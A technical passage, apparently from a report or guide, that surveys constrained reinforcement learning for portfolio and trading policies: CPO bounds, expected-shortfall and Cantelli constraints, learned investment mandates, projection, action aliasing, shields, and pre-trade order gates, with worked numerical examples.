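Here δ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing an action with the new policy instead of the old one. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and a cost of 1 for each breach day, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so a limit of 5% of days corresponds to d = 5. If ε is only 0.01, the bound is 5 + 14 = 19, which allows a policy to break the rule on 19% of days. The bound also does not account for errors in estimating costs from a finite sample.

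In experiments, CPO did better than its bound. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples without touching bombs. CPO stayed near the limit throughout training, while the Lagrangian method overshot or overcorrected before reaching policies that usually complied. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its weight. For a four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to massive breaches, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

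### What an expectation permits

Even a perfect solution to a CMDP limits breaches only on average. A limit of 5% of days allows an average of 12.5 breach days in a 250-day year, whereas an investment mandate, the agreement in which a client tells a fund manager what the fund may hold, allows none. The average is also taken over possible futures, so a policy that complied fully in 19 years out of 20 and broke the rule every day in the other would meet the same 5% limit.

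An average limit can also make random decisions optimal. Suppose a lender can make exceptions to its income rule for a quarter of the applicants who fail it, and all of these applicants look identical and profitable. The best permitted policy approves one in four at random, and the lender may find it hard to explain the decision to those it rejects.

If the cost is never negative, setting d = 0 requires breaches to have probability zero. But C(π) − d can then never be negative, so the multiplier can never fall during training. The usual theory also does not apply, because it assumes, as Belouadah and colleagues do, that some policy keeps C(π) strictly below d. And no finite number of simulated days without a breach can establish that the probability of a breach is exactly zero.

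### Constraining expected shortfall

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the neglect of catastrophic tail events as a reason to constrain a risk measure instead of an average cost. Expected shortfall seems awkward to train on because the policy itself determines which cases fall in the worst share α. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed much of the difficulty in 2000 with a formula that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, write as

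ES(α) = minimum over w of { w + E[ max(L − w, 0) ] / α }.

The value of w that gives the minimum is the VaR, which is £35,000 for desk B in the earlier comparison of two trading desks. With w at £35,000, the amounts by which the desk's five worst losses exceed w add up to £525,000, an average of £5,250 over the hundred results. Dividing by 0.05 gives £105,000, and adding w gives the desk's expected shortfall of £140,000. With w at £50,000, the same calculation gives £142,000, so £50,000 is too high. The formula replaces a condition about the tail with an ordinary expectation and one extra number to learn, w.

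*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2018) trains a policy under a ceiling k on expected shortfall by adjusting four quantities at different speeds. The VaR estimate changes fastest. For a 5% tail, it rises by 19 small units whenever an episode's loss exceeds it and falls by one unit otherwise, so it settles where 5% of losses exceed it. The estimate of expected shortfall is next fastest, followed by the policy. The multiplier on the constraint changes slowest, and rises while expected shortfall is above k.

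The policy update uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises expected shortfall fastest:

∇ES = E[ (L − VaR) ∇log P | L ≥ VaR ].

P is the probability that the policy takes the actions it took in a given episode. Training adjusts the parameters to lower P for the worst episodes, with the most weight on the largest losses. Prashanth proves that training converges to a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better.

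Only episodes in the tail contribute to this gradient. With a 1% tail, that is about ten episodes in a batch of 1,000 simulated ones, so the estimate is noisy. Prashanth addresses this with importance sampling, which draws rare episodes more often and then reweights them.

A limit on expected shortfall also gives some protection against errors in the simulator. Chow and colleagues proved that expected shortfall equals the highest expected loss an adversary could cause by changing the model's probabilities without making any path more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 5%, the policy's expected loss stays within the limit even if a crash is 20 times as likely as the model assumed. The limit gives no protection against a kind of crash that never happens in the simulator, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero.

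### Bounding the chance of a large loss

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, constrain VaR without depending on a handful of tail episodes. They use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss:

P( L ≥ μ + t ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

If losses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1%, the chance of losing 3% or more is at most 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Under a normal distribution it would be about 0.13%. The bound is much higher because it holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. One such distribution loses 3% a tenth of the time and gains a third of a percent otherwise. It reaches the bound exactly, so tightening the bound would require assuming more about the losses.

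To keep the chance of a loss above k at or below α, training requires

(1/α − 1) σ² ≤ (k − μ)² and μ ≤ k.

For α = 2%, the mean loss has to be at least seven standard deviations below k. With k at 3% and a mean of zero, the policy's losses can have a standard deviation of at most 0.43%, compared with 1.46% if losses were normally distributed. A fund that trained under this rule would take less than a third of the risk that the normal assumption permits. In return, because larger losses raise σ, the fund would get some protection against the size of losses, which a plain VaR limit doesn't provide.

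Tangri and Calliess built the constraint into CPO and added the running total of costs to the state, so that the algorithm could estimate the variance step by step. They tested it with a 2% target in three simulations: a walking robot with a limited battery, a robot avoiding hazards and a small frozen lake. Out of 30 training runs in each, 100%, 87% and 87% met the target, compared with 0%, 87% and 53% for a CPO variant that constrained expected shortfall. But the walking robot's reward was only 81, compared with 123 for the expected-shortfall variant and 1,321 for an unconstrained policy.

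These results do not prove that the trained policies meet the target. In the walking task, the median run ended with the mean cost 6.1 standard deviations below the limit, and Cantelli's inequality then guarantees only that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 2.6%. The measured rate was lower, at 0.2%, because the bound is loose. Assuming a normal distribution put the chance about two million times too low. None of the three simulations was financial, and a trading firm would also have to estimate the mean and standard deviation from a price history that may contain no crash.

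### A mandate learned in training

*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a trading policy can learn to follow hard limits. The researchers trained policies to divide a portfolio among ten exchange-traded funds: five in equities, three in bonds, one in gold and one in silver. The policies rebalanced daily, with no cash, borrowing or short positions. The researchers trained each version five times, from different random seeds, on data from June 2005 to the end of 2020, and tested it on data from January 2021 to May 2026.

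The mandate's six rules were a floor and a ceiling each for equities and bonds, a floor for commodities, and a ceiling on concentration, measured as the sum of the squared weights. The thresholds depended on the market regime.

| | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 40–80% | 15–50% | 0–30% |
| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | 30–100% |
| Commodities | 0% or more | 5% or more | 15% or more |
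| Concentration | 0.35 or less | 0.28 or less | 0.40 or less |

A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from observed data, used eight measures of market stress to assign each day to a regime.

One version of the policy subtracted a penalty from the reward for breaches. Another used a differentiable safety term, which measures how far a portfolio is inside or outside each rule's threshold and converts that distance to a score. A portfolio at least two percentage points inside scores 1, one that is two points outside scores about 0.37, and one that is ten points outside scores about 0.01. The product of the six scores approximates the condition that all the rules hold. In every state visited during training, the algorithm draws eight portfolios from the policy, averages their products, and adds the negative logarithm of that average to the training loss, with a weight of 0.15.

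Each rule is a known formula in the portfolio weights, so its derivatives show which way to move each weight during training. This is an advantage over putting a penalty in the reward, where the policy has to find that direction by trial and error. No check corrected the learned policies during the test.

| Strategy | Breach days | Breach days within crises | Total return | Average loss on worst 5% of days |
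|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 3.08% |
| Unconstrained, sees regime | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 2.73% |
| Reward penalty | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 1.82% |
| Safety term | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 1.67% |
| Equal weights | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% | 1.74% |
| Rule-following allocator | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 1.69% |

The safety term removed most of the breaches, and the rest had a median depth of 4.6 percentage points, compared with roughly 20 for the unconstrained policies. Breaches still occurred on 4.8% of days, or about 12 trading days a year. Raising the weight on the safety term from 0.01 cut breaches steeply at first, but they then levelled off near 5%. The comparison with the penalty is less decisive than the gap suggests, because Yıldız and colleagues report six weights for the safety term and only one for the penalty. They did not test a Lagrangian method or CPO.

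They argue that a penalty lets the policy breach the limit in exchange for higher return, whereas the safety term promotes compliance directly. The difference seems to be one of degree, because the training loss is still a weighted sum and a large enough gain in return could outweigh the safety term.

The two strategies that involved no learned policy compare well with the learned ones. The equal-weight portfolio held 50% equities, 30% bonds and 20% commodities, which satisfies the bull and bear rules but breaks the crisis rules. It was in breach on 7.2% of days, slightly more often than the best learned policy, but earned much more. The rule-following allocator used each day's regime label to adjust the equal-weight portfolio just enough to satisfy the rules. It had no breaches and a Sharpe ratio (return divided by volatility) of 0.80, against 0.60 for the policy with the safety term. The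 learned policies' low returns are partly due to a test period that favoured equities over a cautious mandate, but the allocator achieved its higher Sharpe ratio under the same mandate in the same period.

Breaches clustered after changes of regime. The policy was slow to sell equities when a crisis began and slow to buy them back afterwards. With a safety weight of 0.10, it was in breach on 25.6% of the first three days of a crisis and on 12.4% of later crisis days. Yıldız and colleagues attribute about a third of the crisis breaches to late regime detection, since the model can use only data up to the current day. The test had just 97 crisis days, so these figures are rough. The explanation is incomplete, because the audit applied the rules for the same label that the policy received, and a policy that reacts slowly to a new label would produce the same pattern. If the model recognised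 a crisis three days late, the audit did not count breaches of the crisis rules on those days, though a client might.

Yıldız and colleagues set trading costs and slippage to zero in the simulation to isolate compliance from the effects of trading, so the returns are optimistic. The unconstrained policies traded far more than the others, so realistic costs would narrow their lead.

They also found that a policy can comply with rules that change by regime while hardly changing its portfolio. Suppose the crisis ceiling on equities were 45% instead of 30%. A portfolio with 42% in equities could then satisfy the equity rules in all three regimes. Once the policy holds a portfolio well within every regime's rules, the safety term does not push it to change its holdings when the regime changes. Yıldız and colleagues call this the safe-harbour effect. In their tests of four sets of rules with increasing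 overlap, the spread in equity holdings between regimes fell from 26 percentage points with the first set to 1 with the last, and the share of days with a breach fell from 4.8% to zero. A compliance report would show no breaches for the last policy, but a client who wrote different rules for a crisis presumably wanted a different portfolio in one. The firm can test for this before training by checking whether any single portfolio satisfies all the regimes' rules.

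### A VaR limit and sustainability budgets

Enkhsaikhan and Jo (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization (Student Abstract)*, report a portfolio policy with no violations at all. Their limit was on estimated VaR. One neural network chose the portfolio, a second predicted its reward, and a third predicted its VaR from historical returns. With C as the amount by which predicted VaR exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't, training minimised

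−Q + λC + (ρ/2) C²,

where Q is the predicted reward. The squared term makes this an *augmented Lagrangian*. It pushes back at once against a large excess, while λ builds up over time. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that too large a weight on the squared term makes the optimisation ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors cause large swings. Enkhsaikhan and Jo accordingly raised ρ gradually and then capped it.

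With a 0.25% fee on each trade, the constrained policy returned 35.7% a year with 0 violations in the test data. The same learning algorithm without the constraint returned 40.3% with 154 violations, and three other methods returned 27% to 33% with 28 to 187 violations. Performance fell to 94% of the full model's without the squared term and to 96% without the multiplier. The reduction in return from the constraint looks small, but the two-page paper names neither the assets nor the test period. The violation count also records only whether estimated VaR exceeded the limit, so losses may still have exceeded VaR more often than they should have.

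Some limits apply to costs that have no agreed formula, so a model has to estimate them. In *Beyond ESG Scores*, Li, Ke and Cao (2026) trained a network on news, official sources and market data to estimate the environmental, social and governance (ESG) cost of a trade. The network estimated separate costs for buying more of a company in an active controversy, for continuing to hold such a company, and for exposure to trouble at a company's peers. They then trained policies under a limit on the average of each cost. The main test covered 30 large American companies, using data from 2021 and 2022 for training, 2023 for tuning and 2024 for testing. Trades cost 0.05% of the amount traded.

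The paper measured violation by the largest ratio of cost to budget on any test day. This was 2.36 for the unconstrained policy, 1.81 for a standard Lagrangian method and 1.74 for the best method, which was one of the paper's own. The Lagrangian method returned 31.3% and the best method 31.2%, both more than the unconstrained policy's 24.1%. In a second test on 30 European companies, the unconstrained policy's ratio was 8.69 and the lowest was 4.55.

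Every method in both tests went over budget on its worst day, which is possible because training limited only the average. In the European test, CPO's worst day came to 6.2 times the budget, yet its correction step never activated, so its results were exactly the same as those of a version with no cost constraint. The learned cost could also be wrong. Published ESG scores are the usual alternative, but when Li and colleagues used them as the cost, shuffling the scores at random among the companies did not change the returns.

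The same policies also had position limits of 15% in any one company and 35% in any one sector. The software that converted the network's output into a portfolio enforced both limits, so the policies did not have to learn them.

### Training compliance in, or enforcing it at run time

A run-time check can guarantee such a rule, for instance by *projection*, which replaces a forbidden portfolio with the nearest permitted one. Yıldız and colleagues regard a run-time layer as non-negotiable in production, but they also train the policy to follow the rule so that the check has less to correct. Their unconstrained policy that was given the regime held an average of 68% in equities during crises, when the ceiling was 30%. Meeting the ceiling from that average would have meant moving 38% of the fund out of equities, more than half the holding, and the correction rather than the policy's training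 would have determined where that money went. The policy trained with the safety term averaged 23% and would often have needed no change.

That benefit is plausible, but the study did not measure it, since none of its learned policies traded behind a check. Measuring it would require putting both policies behind the same check and comparing their returns after costs. The rule-following allocator complied fully and earned a better return than the policy trained to comply, which suggests the opposite. A run-time check is also easier to update when a client changes a limit, because it needs no retraining. For a rule that software can compute from the proposed portfolio, the check should therefore come first, and training to comply is worth adding only if it improves the portfolios that pass the check.

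The case for building a limit into training is stronger when the limit applies to average or extreme losses. A policy trained without a ceiling on expected shortfall may build up positions that are hard to sell, even if a check compares modelled expected shortfall with the ceiling before each trade. If volatility then rises and pushes the fund over the limit, every permitted trade may be costly. To avoid this, the fund must hold smaller positions beforehand, which a policy can learn to do if its training includes such episodes and counts their cost.

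## Allowing the policy only permitted actions

If software can check a limit using only the proposed portfolio, a firm can design the policy so that it cannot output a forbidden portfolio, or add a step that replaces forbidden proposals with permitted ones.

### Limits built into the output

The last layer of a neural network produces one unrestricted number for each asset, z₁ to zₙ. The *softmax* function turns these numbers into portfolio weights:

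wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [ exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ) ].

Softmax exponentiates each of the policy's outputs and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become portfolio weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and sum to one, so the policy cannot sell short or borrow, whatever it has learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses softmax to enforce these two limits. But softmax can't cap the weight of a single asset, and in this example the first asset takes 67% of the fund.

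Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to a pair of limits on groups of assets. They treat every maximum as a minimum on the remaining assets, so "at most 15% in fossil energy" becomes "at least 85% in everything else". If at least c₁ of the fund must go to group V₁ and at least c₂ to group V₂, the policy builds the portfolio from four portions:

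1. max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1) of the fund goes to assets that belong to both groups.
2. The rest of c₁ goes to any assets in V₁.
3. Whatever V₂ still lacks goes to any assets in V₂.
4. The remainder goes to any assets at all.

Suppose an investor wants at least 30% in green technology and at most 15% in fossil energy, and no company is in both sectors. V₁ is green technology and V₂ is everything except fossil energy, so c₂ is 85%. The first portion is 30% + 85% − 100% = 15% and the second is also 15%, and both go to green companies. Both portions also count towards V₂, so V₂ needs another 55%. The last 15% can go anywhere, because both limits hold even if the policy puts all of it into fossil energy.

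Winkel and colleagues proved that the four portions can produce every permitted portfolio and no others. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then choose the weights within each portion, without a penalty or a multiplier. They ran 100 experiments with monthly rebalancing of 12 Nasdaq-100 shares and cash, using a different random pair of limits each time.

| Method | Average annual return, simulated market | Average return, 2021 prices |
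|---|---|---|
| Simplex decomposition | 32.7% | 55.2% |
| Best constrained-training method | 30.5% | 52.2% |
| Lagrangian method | 29.2% | 49.7% |
| Random permitted portfolios | 20.9% | 33.3% |

The returns are high partly because the researchers picked from shares that had stayed in the index since 2010, which helped every method. The 95% confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap on 2021 prices, so the lead over the best alternative is clearer in the simulation than in the real data. The method also handles at most two limits.

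A second method from the same researchers removes that restriction. In *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024), the policy chooses one weight at a time, within the range that still leaves a permitted choice for the others. With three assets and a cap of 40% on each, it works as follows:

1. The second and third assets can hold at most 80% between them, so the first weight must be between 20% and 40%. The policy picks 30%.
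2. The other two must now share 70%, with neither above 40%, so the second weight must be between 30% and 40%. The policy picks 38%.
3. The third asset gets the remaining 32%.

The software uses linear programming to find both ends of each range. This works for any number of limits that are linear in the weights, such as a maximum average carbon intensity or a minimum dividend yield for the portfolio. The policy learns a probability distribution over each range.

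Choosing allocations in sequence favours the assets that come first. With seven assets, no caps and every value in each range equally likely, the first asset receives 50% of the fund on average, the second 25%, and the last two 1.6% each. Early in training, the policy would hardly ever try a portfolio with much in the last assets. The researchers corrected this by choosing starting distributions that approximate an even draw from all permitted portfolios. Training was slower and produced a worse policy without this correction. Reversing the order of the assets made no significant difference once the correction was applied.

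The researchers compared the method with constrained policy optimisation, a Lagrangian method and several others. They ran three tests, one on a portfolio of 13 assets with five limits and two on non-financial problems, one of which had 611 limits. The sequential method had the highest average reward in all three and never broke a limit. A projection method also had no violations, but every method that relied on training alone had some. The main drawback is computing time, since each decision requires a series of linear programs, and the method does not scale well to very large numbers of assets. The researchers left for future work limits that change with the state, such as a cap on daily turnover, which depends on what the fund already holds.

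### Projection

Projection lets the policy propose any portfolio and then corrects the proposal if necessary. Cutting an excessive weight to the cap and then rescaling can push it back over the cap. Suppose the policy proposes weights of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the cap is again 0.40 for each asset. Cutting the first weight to 0.40 gives (0.40, 0.20, 0.10), which sums to 0.70. Dividing by 0.70 gives (0.57, 0.29, 0.14), so the first weight is still above the cap.

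Euclidean projection instead finds the permitted weights v that minimise

(v₁ − w₁)² + (v₂ − w₂)² + (v₃ − w₃)².

For caps of this kind, the solution adds the same amount τ to every weight, then lowers any result above 0.40 to 0.40 and raises any below zero to zero, with τ chosen so that the final weights sum to one. Here τ is 0.15 and the result is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The 0.30 taken from the first asset is split equally between the other two.

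The nearest portfolio may not be the best replacement. The policy proposed twice as much of the second asset as of the third, and (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) would preserve that ratio within the cap, though its squared distance from the proposal is slightly larger, at 0.140 instead of 0.135. Euclidean distance also counts a percentage point of a government bond the same as a percentage point of a volatile share, so a firm may prefer a distance that accounts for risk or trading costs.

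*Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) uses projection to enforce a risk limit. Its policy divides a portfolio among nine American sector funds and cash. Each day a language model scores the news for signs of stress, and the software uses the scores to construct a set of possible returns for the next day. It sizes the set from past errors, aiming to cover 90% of outcomes. A formula then gives the proposed portfolio's worst loss within the set. If this loss is within a loss budget, the software accepts the proposal. Otherwise, it projects the proposal onto the portfolios that meet the budget.

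In tests on data from 2019 to 2023, the policy without projection returned an average of 12.7% a year and exceeded the loss budget on 51 of 1,256 days. When projection was applied only to proposals that breached the budget, the policy returned 11.7% and never exceeded it. Projecting every day also prevented breaches but returned 10.9%. A pure projection would leave permitted proposals unchanged, but this one also pulls the portfolio slightly towards the previous day's holdings and enforces a volatility cap, so running it daily can affect returns. The version that projects only when needed skips the volatility cap on other days, which may explain part of its higher return.

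The loss budget can also rise with the portfolio's risk, because it is always at least 1.03 times the modelled worst loss of yesterday's holdings. If conditions stayed the same, a policy could double its risk in 24 trading days by increasing it 3% a day, without ever exceeding the budget. The breach count covers only modelled losses.

### Action aliasing

Projection can make learning harder because it turns many different proposals into the same portfolio. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

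| Proposal | After projection | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.135 |
| (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.060 |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.015 |

All three proposals earn the same reward. Suppose the best permitted portfolio has 30% in the first asset. A policy that proposes 70% should move towards 30%, but going from the first row to the second or third doesn't change the result. The gradient in that direction is zero, so training gets no signal to lower the proposed share. It still gets a signal about how to split money between the second and third assets.

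During training, the projection can be part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the learning algorithm is given only the proposed action and the resulting reward, as if the market had made the correction. If it is part of the policy, it becomes the last layer of the network and the algorithm differentiates through it. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same either way. For some algorithms with random policies, even the training updates are identical.

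The placement of the projection matters for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. These policies usually learn from a *critic*, a second network that estimates the value of each action. With projection in the environment, a perfect critic would give all three proposals in the table the same value, leaving no slope to follow. A real critic's errors can leave some slope. With projection in the policy, the derivative through the last layer is exactly zero in the lost direction, however accurate the critic is.

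Markgraf and colleagues tested projection in the policy and in the environment on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a small drone, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With deterministic policies, the two placements did about equally well on the pendulum, but projection in the environment was clearly better on the other three tasks. Several training runs with projection in the policy failed to converge.

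A simple remedy is to subtract from the training reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposal and the correction. The three proposals in the table then earn different rewards, and training favours the one closest to the limit. For projection in the policy, the researchers tried two remedies: adding the squared distance to the training loss, and training a separate critic to predict future penalties. With the better remedy for each task, projection in the policy matched or beat projection in the environment with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Projection in the environment with a distance penalty is therefore a sensible starting point for a portfolio policy, although none of the four tasks involved trading.

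*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes a different kind of correction that avoids aliasing. The method starts from a fixed portfolio well inside the limits, such as equal weights, and draws a line from it to the proposal. For (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the line reaches the cap at about (0.40, 0.31, 0.29). The method stops a little short of that point, and stops closer to it when the proposal is further away. Different proposals therefore always give different portfolios, and the gradient is preserved. However, the method also changes proposals that were already permitted, and it can approach a cap but never reach it. If the best portfolio holds exactly 40% of an asset, the policy can only hold slightly less.

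### Shields

A *shield* sits between the policy and the market and replaces or blocks actions that break a specification. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield by the set of actions it allows in each state. The shield changes the policy's choice only if that choice is outside the set. For a card issuer that can raise, hold or cut a credit limit, the shield might remove "raise" for anyone who missed a payment last month. With Q-learning, the replacement is the remaining action with the highest Q-value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the critic learn from the action the system actually carried out.

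A shield can also block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a trading desk must end the day with no position and can sell at most 10,000 shares a minute. With six minutes left it holds 50,000 shares, and the policy proposes to spend the next minute buying 5,000 more. The purchase breaks no limit yet, but it would leave the desk with 55,000 shares and time to sell only 50,000, so the shield blocks it. Checking every decision this way ensures that the desk can sell its whole position in time, provided it can sell 10,000 shares a minute until the close.

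When the outcome of an action is uncertain, a shield usually limits the probability of a breach. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees during and after training, but only for problems with a finite number of states and known probabilities for the events that affect safety. Nobody knows those probabilities for a market. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates them from data and allows for estimation error, so the shield achieves the required probability of safety with a stated level of confidence. That confidence applies to the process that generated the data, and a market's behaviour may later change.

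*RECREG* (2026) relies on a safe fallback policy and gives each step a risk allowance. The probability of ever breaking the specification is at most ε if the allowances sum to at most ε and the fallback policy alone would keep the risk within ε from the start. For a total of 1% over 250 trading days, each day could be allowed 0.004%. That is one breach in 25,000 trading days, or about a century, so a firm could not confirm the daily figure from market history.

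### A risk budget carried in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, describe a shield that needs no model of the environment. It adds one number to the state, the budget x, which is the expected future cost that the policy may still incur. A critic learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the lowest expected future cost achievable after taking action a in state s. At each step:

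1. The policy proposes a probability for each action and assigns part of the risk budget to it.
2. The shield raises any assignment that is smaller than the critic's estimate for that action.
3. If the average assignment, weighted by the probabilities, fits within x, the proposal stands.
4. If it doesn't fit, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action that the critic considers safest.
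5. If even the safest action has an estimated cost above x, the shield takes it anyway.

After the action, the software updates x to reflect the new state.

Suppose the cost is the number of days on which a fund exceeds an internal risk limit, and the remaining budget is 2.5 days. The policy proposes a trade that the critic estimates will lead to at least four such days, while the safest action leads to one. Ignoring discounting, the shield allows the trade with probability one half, because the average of four and one is 2.5. So half the time, the fund makes a trade expected to exceed the whole budget. This satisfies a limit on expected cost but would not satisfy a hard limit on breaches.

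The guarantee also depends on the critic's accuracy. If the starting budget x₀ is large enough to cover the critic's estimate for the safest course, then

expected total cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for costs and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the second term is 20. A budget of 10 would then guarantee only that the expected cost is at most 30. A trading firm also has no way to measure Δ, since the largest error may be in a market state that it has never seen.

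Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. Its cost stayed under the threshold throughout training in two tasks with a speed limit, and after the first few steps in two circling tasks. In the two hardest tasks, the average cost was within the threshold, but some of the spread between runs was above it. Most of the other methods broke the limit more often. The exception was PPO-Saute, which was safe in every task but earned very little reward in the two hardest. The experiments suggest that ProSh controls average cost better than the bound guarantees, but they do not test it in a market.

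The guarantees differ as follows.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Limit built into the output | Every proposed action is within the limit | The formula and its inputs are correct |
| Projection | Every corrected action is within the limit | Some permitted action exists |
| Shield that looks ahead | No sequence of actions leads to a breach | The model covers everything that can happen |
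| Probabilistic shield | The probability of a breach stays below a ceiling | The probabilities or their error bounds are correct |
| ProSh | Expected total cost stays near the budget | The cost critic is accurate |

### Limits that depend on more than the portfolio

The strongest guarantees are for limits that are known functions of the portfolio weights, such as caps on single holdings, minimums for groups of assets and ceilings on concentration. Yıldız and colleagues tested an investment mandate of this kind. Their policy was a *price-taker*, meaning that its trades did not move prices, and the simulator gave it exactly the weights it chose. Yıldız and colleagues point out that a guarantee from a correcting layer disappears if someone removes the layer. These methods also suit caps on order size and on loan repayments relative to income, because the software has the relevant figures when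 it makes each decision.

Some limits are computable but still awkward to project onto. A fund might require every holding to be either zero or at least 2%, to avoid tiny positions. A proposed holding of 1% is equally close to 0% and 2%, so the nearest permitted portfolio may not be unique. The results of Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex permitted set, in which any mixture of two permitted portfolios is also permitted. The 2% minimum breaks that assumption, so the fund would need a slower search and a way to settle ties.

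Limits that depend on future prices are harder to guarantee. If a fund puts 40% into a share that then rises by 10% while everything else stays flat, the holding becomes 42.3% of the fund. To stay within a 40% cap after such a rise, the holding must start at no more than 37.7%, and a larger rise would still break the cap. A limit on tomorrow's loss has the same problem, because projection can only act on an estimate of that loss.

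Orders may also fill only in part. Suppose technology shares are at their 40% cap, and the policy sells shares in one technology company worth 10% of the fund and buys the same amount of another, with cash available to cover the purchase until the sale fills. The target portfolio is permitted, but if the purchase fills first, technology temporarily reaches 50%. The firm can send the sale first and wait, but the purchase price may rise in the meantime. Market impact also creates a gap between the target and actual portfolios, because a large order changes the price that the software used to compute the weights. Independent pre-trade controls can check an order, but they can't guarantee how it will fill.

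### When no permitted action exists

Sometimes the limits rule out every available action. Three assets with a cap of 30% each can hold only 90% of a fund, so a policy that must invest everything has no permitted portfolio. Adding cash as a fourth asset without a cap solves this. Winkel and colleagues discarded random pairs of limits that had no solution, and Markgraf and colleagues assumed at least one safe action exists in every state they considered. A firm can test fixed limits for such conflicts before deploying the policy, but price changes can create new ones later.

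Suppose a fund may hold at most 40% of its money in one share and is already at that cap. The share's price then rises by half while everything else stays flat, so the share is now 50% of the fund. If another rule limits sales to 5% of the fund per day, the fund can only reduce the holding to 45% today. No trade satisfies both rules, and the fund needs at least two days to get back to the cap. If the exchange suspends trading in the share, the fund can't reduce the holding at all.

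Zarei and colleagues programmed fallbacks for when their projection finds no solution. The software multiplies the loss budget by 1.25, then 1.5, then 2, and loosens the turnover and volatility limits at the same time. If none of these works, it switches to a preset mix of cash, consumer staples, utilities and healthcare. This keeps the system running, but the loss budget is not a hard limit, because the software may double it. Switching to the preset mix can also require large sales in a falling market.

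A firm should decide in advance which limit may be broken when the policy can't meet both. In the example of the 50% holding, it could keep the limit on daily sales and require the policy to reduce the excess as quickly as that limit allows. Similarly, American funds that exceed their VaR limit must return below it promptly. The software should record the breach and alert staff, who can decide whether to sell faster.

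The check must also allow trades that make a breach smaller. A rule that rejects any trade leaving the share above the 40% cap would block a sale that cuts it from 50% to 45%, and the fund would stay at 50%. Systems that block orders often use doing nothing as the safe default, but here it would be the worst option. A better rule accepts a trade if the result is within the cap, or if the fund is already over the cap and the trade reduces the excess without breaking another limit.

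## Checking each order outside the model

Projection and shields correct what a single policy proposes. A firm can also check every order at the point where it leaves the firm's systems, whether the order comes from a neural network, a language-model agent, an older algorithm or a human trader. A *pre-trade gate* is a program that runs the firm's pre-trade controls at that point.

### An order's path through the gate

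Suppose a fund caps its holding in one company at $10 million. It holds $4 million and has open orders to buy another $2 million when its policy sends an order to buy $3 million more. A gate would handle the new order as follows:

1. It takes in the order as a fixed set of fields, such as account, share, side, quantity and price, and rejects it if any field is missing or malformed.
2. It looks up the fund's position, its open orders and a current price, all in records that the policy can't change.
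3. It tests the order. Caps on size and price need only the order and the current price. The cap on the holding needs a total, and here 4 + 2 + 3 is less than 10.
4. It reserves $3 million of the remaining $4 million for this order, which leaves $1 million for later ones.
5. It releases the order to the market. If the order had failed a test, the gate would have returned a rejection with the reason.
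6. It logs the order, the figures it used, the limits in force and the result.

For purchases, the test on the total is

P + B + q ≤ L,

where P is the position, B is the value of open orders to buy, q is the new order and L is the limit. The gate ignores open orders to sell, because they may never fill. A fund that can sell short needs the mirror-image test for sales, which ignores open orders to buy.

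After releasing an order, the gate must keep the reservation current. As the order fills, the amount moves from B to P. If the policy cancels the order, the gate frees the reservation only when the exchange confirms the cancellation, since the order can still fill before the request arrives. An order to buy at any price has no stated value, so the gate reserves an amount based on a price somewhat above the current price. Cancellations should skip the limit tests, because blocking them would keep unwanted orders in the market.

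The gate also needs a rule for missing data. If the position records stop updating, the gate can't determine whether an order would raise or lower the fund's risk. Rejecting every order is usually the safest default, provided staff have another way to close positions.

### Running totals and reservations

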